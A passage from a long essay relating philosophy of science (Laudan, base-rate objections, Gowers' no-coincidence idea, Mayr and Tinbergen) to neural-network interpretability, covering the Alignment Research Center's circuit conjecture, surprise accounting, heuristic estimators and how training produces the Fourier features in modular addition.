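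Laudan also found theories that referred to real things and still failed for a long time. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because atomic theory worked so badly. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move failed for about thirty years, while geologists who denied it had a successful science. Laudan concluded that neither truth nor success guarantees the other.

Putnam and others had limited their claim to mature sciences. Laudan answered that this leaves the success of immature sciences unexplained, and that the ether belonged to nineteenth-century physics, which surely counts as mature. A better reply is that false theories succeed because parts of them are approximately true. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes this as one of the most prominent realist strategies. A common example is Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which led to the surprising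 prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. François Arago then observed the spot. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration of the ether, but the prediction depends on how waves add up, and that part of his theory has survived.

If realists identify the responsible parts in hindsight, by checking which ones survived, the claim that responsible parts survive becomes true by definition. They need to show from the original derivation which assumptions the result depended on, as one can with the bright spot. This makes the claim testable, but much narrower than the claim that successful theories are true.

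### How many theories are true to begin with?

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argued that both sides of the scientific realism debate had left out the base rate. In their example, a standard one, a medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, which is the base rate, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. A positive result then means about a 2% chance of illness, even though the test is quite good.

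Now let $T$ mean that a theory is true and $S$ that it is successful. The no-miracles argument relies on $\Pr(S\mid T)$ being high and $\Pr(S\mid\text{not }T)$ being low. But

$$\Pr(T\mid S)=\frac{\Pr(S\mid T)\Pr(T)}{\Pr(S\mid T)\Pr(T)+\Pr(S\mid\text{not }T)\Pr(\text{not }T)},$$

and $\Pr(T)$, the base rate of true theories, may be tiny. Magnus and Callender give an example in which a theory has a 90% chance of success overall, a 95% chance if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. This makes a successful theory 99.7% likely to be true, but only because the figures already imply a base rate of about 94%. If realists know the base rate from other evidence, they don't need the argument, and if they simply assume a high one, they assume what they set out to prove.

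Laudan's argument has the same gap. If six out of seven successful past theories were false, success may be a poor sign of truth, or nearly all past theories may have been false. In the second case, a realist can say that a larger share of present theories are true.

*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) limits realism to well-established theories, so a low rate of truth among current theories in general would be irrelevant. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) points out that neglecting a base rate is a fallacy only for someone who has access to it. These replies clear realists of an elementary mistake, but $\Pr(T)$ is still unknown for whichever group of theories a realist wants to defend.

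Dawid and Hartmann, in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, defend a version of the argument that they consider closer to the original. Roughly, they argue that the rate at which theories in a field succeed is evidence about the base rate of true theories. Suppose half of the theories succeed and a false one would succeed only 5% of the time. Then at least 47% of them must be true, and a successful one is at least about 95% likely to be true. The argument's weak point is that the success rate is hard to measure. Magnus and Callender observe that we cannot list all the candidates that scientists considered, and that the theories in textbooks are there largely because they succeeded.

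Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular cases. Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments gave good reasons to believe in atoms, and those reasons did not depend on what share of all theories are true. When physicists discovered the W particle, they had to know how often other events would look the same, which they could work out from independently tested theories about those events.

### The algorithm as theory

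In interpretability, the proposed algorithm and its alignment map serve as the theory, and the activations and outputs that researchers record, with and without swaps, as the observations. A realist explains a match by saying that the network really computes the way the algorithm describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a no-miracles argument about a single network when they argue that an explanation which keeps predicting activations probably approximates the real one.

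The base-rate objection applies to that argument too, but researchers can estimate more of the numbers. A null model gives them the false-alarm rate, much as physicists calculated how often other events would look like a W particle. It doesn't give them the base rate, which here is the probability, before any test, that the proposed algorithm was the right one. The network discussed earlier had 56 possible formulas for its task. If exactly one were right and each wrong one had a 5% chance of passing the test, 2.75 wrong formulas would pass on average, and a formula that passed would have only about a 27% chance of being right.

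Van Fraassen's doubts about unobservable things apply less well to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the features in a network to subatomic particles, since researchers have to posit them to explain what they see. But if a feature is a direction in the activations, researchers can calculate it from recorded numbers, and in this respect it is more like the mouse than the electron. A strict follower of van Fraassen might object that nobody sees activations with the naked eye. It is still uncertain whether the feature is the right way to divide up those numbers. Ptolemy's two models of the Sun raise a similar problem, which doesn't depend on anything being unobservable.

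Astronomers could only observe the planets. Newton could not replace Jupiter with a lighter planet to see whether it took two days longer to orbit the Sun, but researchers can make the equivalent change in a neural network thousands of times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that interpretability researchers' observations are exact and their experiments perfectly repeatable. They also write that natural scientists look for a mathematical description of what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematical description and use experiments to understand it.

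For this reason no one has to discover a new law of nature to explain a match in a network. In a small enough network we can do what Newton did for Kepler's law. For the toy network that compares two pairs, let $d=|x_1-x_2|$ and $d'=|x_3-x_4|$. From the weights, $h_1+h_2=d$ and $h_3+h_4=d'$, so the output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d-d'|-0.99\,(d+d')\big).$$

This is above zero only if the smaller difference is less than 1/199 of the larger one. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, that happens exactly when one pair differs and the other does not, as the three-step algorithm requires. But the formula also shows that the match fails for some other inputs. On $(1,\,0,\,0.5,\,0.501)$ both pairs differ, so the algorithm returns 1, but the network outputs about 0.008, which counts as 0. The earlier swaps could not have revealed this error because they used only 0s and 1s.

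No one can yet do this for a whole language model, whose equations are just as available but far too long to simplify by hand. A match in such a model may therefore remain unexplained, as Kepler's law was before Newton, even though nothing in the model is hidden. Laudan's warning also applies to the algorithms and features that researchers propose, since later work may replace them, but not to the weights, whose values are known.

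### Realists and pragmatists

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside a network, as a type of scientific realism because it aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. The paper favours pragmatism, which treats explanations as models that are useful for prediction, manipulation and control. On this view, a network has no single correct explanation, because different purposes need different descriptions.

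The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the paper treats the best explanation as an objective fact about the network once researchers have stated what they are trying to estimate. It lets realists keep their view but requires evidence that singles out one algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe that each network has one ur-explanation to extract, need that evidence as much as anyone. The paper cites van Fraassen among its pragmatists, but he required only that a theory be right about what is observable in the actual world. Someone who wants to control a network also needs to know what would happen after swaps that nobody has run.

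Pragmatists also need the tests that realists need, because an explanation may score well on a benchmark of usefulness even when one extracted from a random network would score just as well. Ptolemy could use simplicity to choose between his two models of the Sun, but simplicity does not help with the network that copies its input into two interchangeable units.

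## When is a match too improbable to leave unexplained?

Mathematicians have their own version of the argument from miracles. In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2023) argues that mathematicians' confidence in an unproved statement depends on how likely they think it is that there is a reason for it. In his view, surprising mathematical facts never hold by pure accident. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, calls this the no-coincidence principle. If something similar holds for neural networks, whether a match needs explaining depends on how improbable it is.

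### The digits of pi

Mathematicians believe that the ten digits appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If the first million digits after the decimal point were random, each digit would be expected to appear about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300. The digit 3 appears 100,229 times. If it had made up 11% of the digits, the excess would have been 33 standard deviations, and mathematicians would have looked for the cause. Gowers expects the digits to appear equally often in the long run because he sees no sign of any reason for an imbalance, least of all one that wouldn't show in the first million digits.

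A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and for most of the way up the number line, slightly more of the primes so far have left 3 than 1. Roughly, primes and their powers combined split evenly between the two remainders, and the squares of odd primes all leave 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave 3. Mathematicians find this convincing, although the only proofs depend on strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

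Some truths seem to need no reason. Freeman Dyson, writing for Edge, proposed that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. He believed this because the digits of large powers of two look random, so a reversal that gave a power of five would be very unlikely. He also believed that nobody could prove it. The statement is unsurprising, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for it.

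Gowers restricts the principle to statements that are sufficiently natural. Without some restriction it would fail, because anyone can copy twenty consecutive digits from the middle of π and announce that π has those digits there. The chance of such a match was one in $10^{20}$, but the improbability comes entirely from how the statement was written. The principle is also unproven, and Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, compares it to a religious belief that most mathematicians hold.

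### A version for circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if every gate is, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits $C$ that map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and the property $P(C)$ that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

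The conjecture is that there is a single algorithm $V$, the verifier, which receives the circuit and an advice string $a$, runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

1. For every $C$ with the property $P$, there is an advice string $a$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, for which $V(C,a)=1$.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $a$ exists.

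The property $P$ plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, since the other $2n$ bits are free. If the circuit scrambled its input completely, each of their outputs would end in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so we should expect $2^n$ hits. The chance of none is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit. The chance that they all miss is about $e^{-1024}$, or less than 1 in $10^{444}$.

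Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in zeros into one ending in ones. The Center conjectures that every circuit with the property has it because of some structure, and that the verifier can identify this structure when given a short string.

The Center first considered a different property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, but a verifier could usually check this without any advice by trying a few random inputs. In the reversible circuits, hits can be so rare that random trials would probably miss them.

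The 99% figure allows the verifier to accept some circuits that have a suspicious structure but lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ different strings matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of breaking the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. If nothing further explains why the lucky 37% have it, the verifier has to accept every circuit of this kind.

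If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a short proof of the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP = coNP means that whenever a search of this sort has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this is false. The Center's conjecture is much weaker and requires only evidence that seldom exists for random circuits.

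### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to measure how much an explanation explains. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is the surprise of the explanation itself (how many things in it just happened to work out) plus the surprise that remains once we have the explanation.

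The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs and feed into one last gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. If each output could as easily have been FALSE, this result carries 256 bits of surprise. Each row of the table adds an observation to those above it.

| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
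|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Noticing the OR gate adds one bit to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$ bits, because an OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 pairs of connections, so describing it adds 15 bits. This pattern makes the two halves of the circuit disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125, but the total of explanation and remaining surprise barely falls. Another 7 bits for the pairs of AND and OR gates show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. The explanation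 is complete, since the circuit's designer built it by copying and negating a random top half.

We can stop asking why once we have an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, even a lookup table may be the best explanation available.

We can apply the same accounting to a match, although this calculation is not the Center's. The toy network that compares two pairs passed all 256 swaps for the variable $B_1$. If each swap were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no connection to the second pair of inputs, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ have none to the first. After a swap, the network is therefore in the same state as on an ordinary input made from the source's first pair and the base's second pair. It answers all sixteen ordinary inputs correctly,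 so it must pass every swap. This explanation uses 8 bits for the eight missing connections, if each was as likely to be present as absent, and leaves 16 bits for the sixteen correct answers. That makes 24 bits in total, so most of the 256 came from counting the same few facts many times.

### Coincidences that a search turns up

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, has added a caveat to the principle. A coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is far below $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of bits of selection that went into finding it. Suppose a family has 1,024 members, so that picking one out takes 10 bits, and each member has a 1% chance of showing some pattern. About ten members will show it by chance, and none of the ten needs a reason.

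The caveat matters even for the Center's own conjecture. A chance of $e^{-1024}$ amounts to about 1,477 bits of surprise. The Center suggests random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and writing one down for $n=10$ takes about 26,000 bits. There are so many of these circuits that, if they all behaved like random scramblers, many would have the property by luck. However, the surprise grows exponentially with $n$, while the length of the description grows only a little faster than $n^3$. By $n=17$ the surprise is about 189,000 bits and the description is at most 139,000, so we should expect no circuit to have the property by luck. The conjecture therefore depends on large circuits, and the $n=10$ example only illustrates the arithmetic.

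Hilton was writing about mathematical statements, and applying his caveat to interpretability goes beyond what he claimed. Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers of a language model for 1,000 concepts with four kinds of probe. That makes 128,000 attempts, or about 17 bits of selection. If a random network would produce a given match one time in 1,000, the researcher should expect 128 such matches by chance and doesn't need to explain them. A match with a chance of one in a billion does need explaining, because only about one in 8,000 searches of this size would produce one by luck. This is the problem of multiple comparisons, and a null model is one way to estimate the chances.

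Fitting an alignment map is also a search, and often a much larger one. A rotation of a sixteen-unit layer has 120 adjustable numbers. If each matters to a precision of 8 bits, the training procedure has in effect chosen among $2^{960}$ maps, so a perfect score on 500 of the swaps it was trained on might be luck. A perfect score on 500 new, independent swaps would rule out luck, because the search had no chance to select for them.

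Surprise accounting also suggests how much extra complexity in an alignment map a gain in accuracy justifies, a question that Sutter and colleagues left open. Each added bit of complexity should remove at least one bit of surprise from the results. By this standard, a non-linear map with thousands of parameters could pass every swap and still explain less than a rotation that fails a few. But two careful researchers could reach different totals, because the number of bits in a map depends on how they write it down, and the surprise of a result depends on what they expect by chance.

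### Guessing well without a proof

Research on compact proofs shows that understanding a network can make a proof about it shorter. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this will work for large networks, because a proof has to account for every possible interaction between the parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour. Proving that something lacks structure is especially hard. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, and we would need to prove many facts of that kind about a large network.

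The Center therefore wants heuristic explanations, in which one assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. In the expression $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and each $x_i$ is a random bit, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so assuming independence gives an estimate of $\tfrac1{16}$ for the whole expression. Once someone notices that both brackets contain $x_2$, the estimate rises to $\tfrac18$, which is correct. Unlike a proof, such an explanation can be overturned by further evidence. For a small network that picks out the largest of several numbers, the Center's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from compact proofs.

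Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, describe how an algorithm for such reasoning should behave. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, the algorithm should estimate 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the total to 90.5 without changing the estimates for the other nineteen. Once the algorithm has all twenty digits, its estimate should equal the true sum, 78. It should also be unable to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could predict. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, for one simple class of problems, even finding the best correction of a basic type is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

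In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gave the programme a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them the squared error is about $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. According to the principle, for every type of network there is an estimator that is at least as accurate in about the same time, given an explanation no longer than roughly the network's own description. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it works from the network's structure and does not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, though the Center has not fully defined the term.

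Suppose that, as far as anyone has explained, a network's outputs on $n$-bit inputs should average 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives $100/2^n$, because it has no explanation connecting the tested inputs to the others. If the network really does always output 1, there should be a short explanation, which the estimator needs to give the right answer. The samples are evidence that this explanation exists, but they don't provide it. In interpretability, a high score over many swaps is also evidence from samples.

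The potential gain is largest for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, anyone who knows this can estimate its probability from about three million runs, whereas someone who only watches for disasters would need about $10^{18}$. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

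### Random networks and trained ones

Applying the no-coincidence conjecture to neural networks requires knowing what they do by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs on different inputs are almost independent. The answer depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the function that each unit applies to its total input. If the signals for two inputs have correlation $k$ at one layer, then at the next layer they have

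$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{\mathbb E[\sigma(z_1)\,\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $k$. Uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated only if $\mathcal C(0)=0$, which requires $\sigma$ to average zero. The function tanh does. ReLU does not, and its $\mathcal C(0)$ is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Through many layers of ReLU units the correlation climbs towards 1, and the network treats all inputs alike. Subtracting a constant from ReLU removes the problem.

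Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. The property they treat as rare is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose $n$ numbers are all negative. As stated, this property does not seem to be rare. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is 1 and the chance of none is again about 37%. The verifier would have to accept some advice for 37% of random networks and reject all advice for 99% of them, which is impossible. A stricter property would repair this, such as requiring that no input make the first $n/2$ outputs all negative, which has a chance of about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also note that their networks are only approximately random, and are less close to random than reversible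 circuits are.

The matching sampling principle has produced firmer results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, with random weights and $n$ units per layer. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more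 than 100, and its advantage grew as the events to be estimated became rarer. The Center has since opened a public contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

These networks had no learned structure to explain, so the results are useful here mainly as a baseline. If a trained network's average output is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, the no-coincidence principle implies that training added some structure that accounts for the gap.

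The programme has made the least progress on using that structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026 by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which pointing out structure improves an estimate. He writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". A related plan, to detect when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold. According to the preface to the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Center has also not worked directly on the no-coincidence conjecture for some time, though its belief in the conjecture still partly supports the whole agenda.

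### Reasons that nobody can read, find or state

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by chance. A refutation is also unlikely soon. The conjecture would follow from NP = coNP, so refuting it would also prove that P and NP differ, which is the most famous open problem in computer science. The Center says it would like to know if the conjecture is false, and that it might then lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. It also hopes to find a verifier that appears to work, even without a proof.

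An explanation of this type may also be useless to a human reader. The Center accepts this and doubts that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. In *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable, because an algorithm is supposed to use it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often a model will fail, but less satisfying for a researcher who wants to understand a match. The algorithm might predict whether the match will hold on new inputs without showing how the internal state produces the output.

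A more basic objection is that some regularities may have no short reason. Critics of the conjecture cite Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that the behaviour of many simple programs has no explanation shorter than running them. Researchers at the Center answer that most such facts are unsurprising. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, nobody should expect a reason for that number, because the program had to do something. The critics also cite Gödel's work, which implies that some true statements have only absurdly long proofs. The Center replies that a reason need not be a proof, as with the remainders of primes. This reply helps, but any single verifier has limits, and the conjecture requires one verifier to work for every circuit that has the property.

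The evidence for the principle comes largely from the history of mathematics and physics. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a clean computational experiment. But mathematicians tend to choose problems that look likely to have satisfying answers. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that what complexity theory has established about proofs makes it strange that mathematicians find reasons as often as they do. Their record is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks, which nobody selected for having elegant explanations.

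Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He puts the chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. One reason for caution is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a match inside it could have a good reason that no one could recover from the finished network. The Center's answer is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

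## Can training explain why a model's internals match its behaviour?

For a few small networks, researchers can derive an internal structure from the training data and objective. This explains why the structure is there, but not how it produces the output. Biologists have long treated these as separate questions.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire started its flight south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold front triggered its departure. Natural selection had also favoured warblers that left in time, because they eat insects and would starve in a northern winter. Mayr called the day length and the weather proximate causes and the evolutionary history an ultimate cause, and even a complete account of one kind of cause doesn't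 explain the other.

In *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), Niko Tinbergen further divided the study of behaviour into four questions: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Swap experiments address the question about mechanism. Development corresponds to training, and survival value corresponds to how much a structure lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Evolution corresponds only loosely to the way engineers carry designs over from one model to the next. The analogy is limited because natural selection selects among individuals in a population, whereas training adjusts a single network step by step.

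Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that interpretability has generally focused more on describing what networks learn than on explaining how and why it forms. They propose a complementary science, learning mechanics, that would derive coarse properties of trained networks from the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. They think the obstacle is complexity, since all four can be inspected. They hope learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution does for biology.

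One of their examples resembles the history of Kepler's law. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that, late in training, the last hidden layer of a classifier maps the examples of each class to a tight cluster, and the clusters are evenly spaced. A year later Zhu and colleagues showed that this arrangement minimises the usual loss when training also slightly penalises large weights. But the programme is far from complete, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the data and the architecture how fast a language model's loss will fall as the model grows.

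### Adding on a circle

The best-studied case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a clock with $p=5$ hours, numbered 0 to 4, $3+4$ is 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task, with $p$ a prime number, and worked out its algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles by combining rotations, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

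$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where the frequency $k$ is a whole number from 1 to $(p-1)/2$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. For $3+4$ on the five-hour clock, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
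| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores only 0.69 higher than the best wrong answers when the model uses one frequency. When it uses both, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the right answer's lead grows to 2.5.

A simpler network can compute these scores without any explicit rotation. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks in which each hidden unit computes $(u_a+v_b)^2$ and adds this, times a weight $w_c$, to the score of candidate $c$. Suppose the weights are cosine waves of the same frequency, so that $u_a=\cos(2\pi ka/p+\theta_u)$, and likewise for $v_b$ and $w_c$. The phases $\theta$ set where each wave starts. The square then contains the term

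$$2u_av_b=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b)}{p}+\theta_u+\theta_v\right)+\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k(a-b)}{p}+\theta_u-\theta_v\right).$$

If $\theta_w=\theta_u+\theta_v$, multiplying by $w_c$ gives half the score in the formula above, plus other terms that cancel across units with suitably spread phases.

This is a proximate explanation. It shows how cosine waves produce the right answers, but not why the weights are cosine waves. Other networks of the same form get every sum right with weights that mix many frequencies.

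Morwani and colleagues derived the waves from the margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer across all input pairs. Scaling up all the weights can raise the margin, so they fixed the total size of the weights and asked which network has the largest margin. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that if the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, the margin of the network that best meets the objective approaches the largest possible one as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

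The central step uses the strength of each frequency $j$ in a unit's weights, written $\hat u(j)$, $\hat v(j)$ and $\hat w(j)$. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, the unit adds to the margin in proportion to

$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

while the limit on size applies to the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose this sum may not exceed 1. A unit that spends everything on one frequency can give each of its three strengths a square of $\tfrac13$, and their product is $(\tfrac13)^{3/2}$, or about 0.19. Dividing the same amount between two frequencies gives $2\times(\tfrac16)^{3/2}$, or about 0.14. Concentrating on one frequency is therefore better, and every unit of a maximum-margin network does so. The theorem also shows that the network as a whole uses every frequency, as both rows were needed in the table to bring the wrong answers level.

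The proof assumes squared activations, at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units and a training set that contains every possible sum. It also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. Engineers normally use a different measure, but this one makes it easy to combine the best individual units into a best network. The choice is a little like the $\sqrt a$ that Kepler needed to derive his own law. But Morwani and colleagues can defend their choice better than Kepler could, because the same method also let them derive the weights for two other kinds of task. One was combining the elements of a group, such as the ways of reordering five objects, where other researchers had already observed the pattern.

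Experiments on networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions partly agreed with it. In networks with ReLU units and the usual penalty, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90% of a unit's power, compared with almost exactly 100% in networks that met the assumptions.

### From the best network to an actual training run

A proof about the best possible network doesn't show that training will reach it, and most later work on modular addition has tried to close this gap. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still called a precise explanation of the waves an open problem. It analyses training as a series of plateaus and predicts that the waves' frequencies appear in separate steps.

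He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used a standard optimiser to train a network of 512 ReLU units to add hours on a 23-hour clock. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. Each unit's output phase was twice its input phase, as expected from the condition $\theta_w=\theta_u+\theta_v$ when both numbers use the same input weights. He, Wang and colleagues also proved how a unit comes to have one frequency when activations are squared and starting weights are small. Within each unit, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best initial alignment of phases grows exponentially faster than the others.

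The random starting weights therefore determine whether a given unit ends up with frequency 3 or 8, while the margin argument explains why each unit has only one frequency and why no frequency is missing. Lipton's example of the red-haired club likewise has one explanation for the individual case and another for the overall pattern.

The same study also covers grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and fairly suddenly, starts to get new ones right. He and colleagues divide the process into memorisation and two later stages, during which the pressure to keep weights small removes leftover noise and leaves the waves. This describes in more detail the change from stored answers to general methods that Geiger and colleagues mentioned.

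*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) identifies which statistics of the training examples enter the largest terms of the weight updates, and derives the waves from those statistics. It points out that training need not find waves even if they can do modular addition, and it criticises an earlier analysis for breaking the weights into waves from the start.

### A shape predicted before anyone measured it

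In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted a structure before looking for it, whereas in modular addition the explanation came after the discovery. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov processes, which emit symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see.

One of their examples produces the pattern 0, 1, R, 0, 1, R, and so on, where R is a random 0 or 1. It has three hidden states: "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit R". Someone who reads the sequence from an unknown starting point can only assign probabilities to these states. If $\eta$ lists the probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of emitting symbol $x$ and moving to each state, then after seeing $x$ the reader should change them to

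$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before reading anything, the probabilities are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. After reading 1 and then 0, they are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, a reader who had already seen 1 and then 0 knows that a 1 must follow, while a reader who had seen nothing before it gives 1 a probability of two thirds. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next symbol could not tell these two cases apart.

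Shai and colleagues therefore expected the activations to encode the full probabilities. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for a process called Mess3 the points form a fractal. After training a transformer with 64 activations per position, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the triangle and found the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which point went with which input.

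A second process has 36 possible sets of probabilities, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The distances between these sets accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's encodings of them ($R^2=0.95$). The distances between next-symbol forecasts accounted for 31%. No single layer contained the whole shape, which appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

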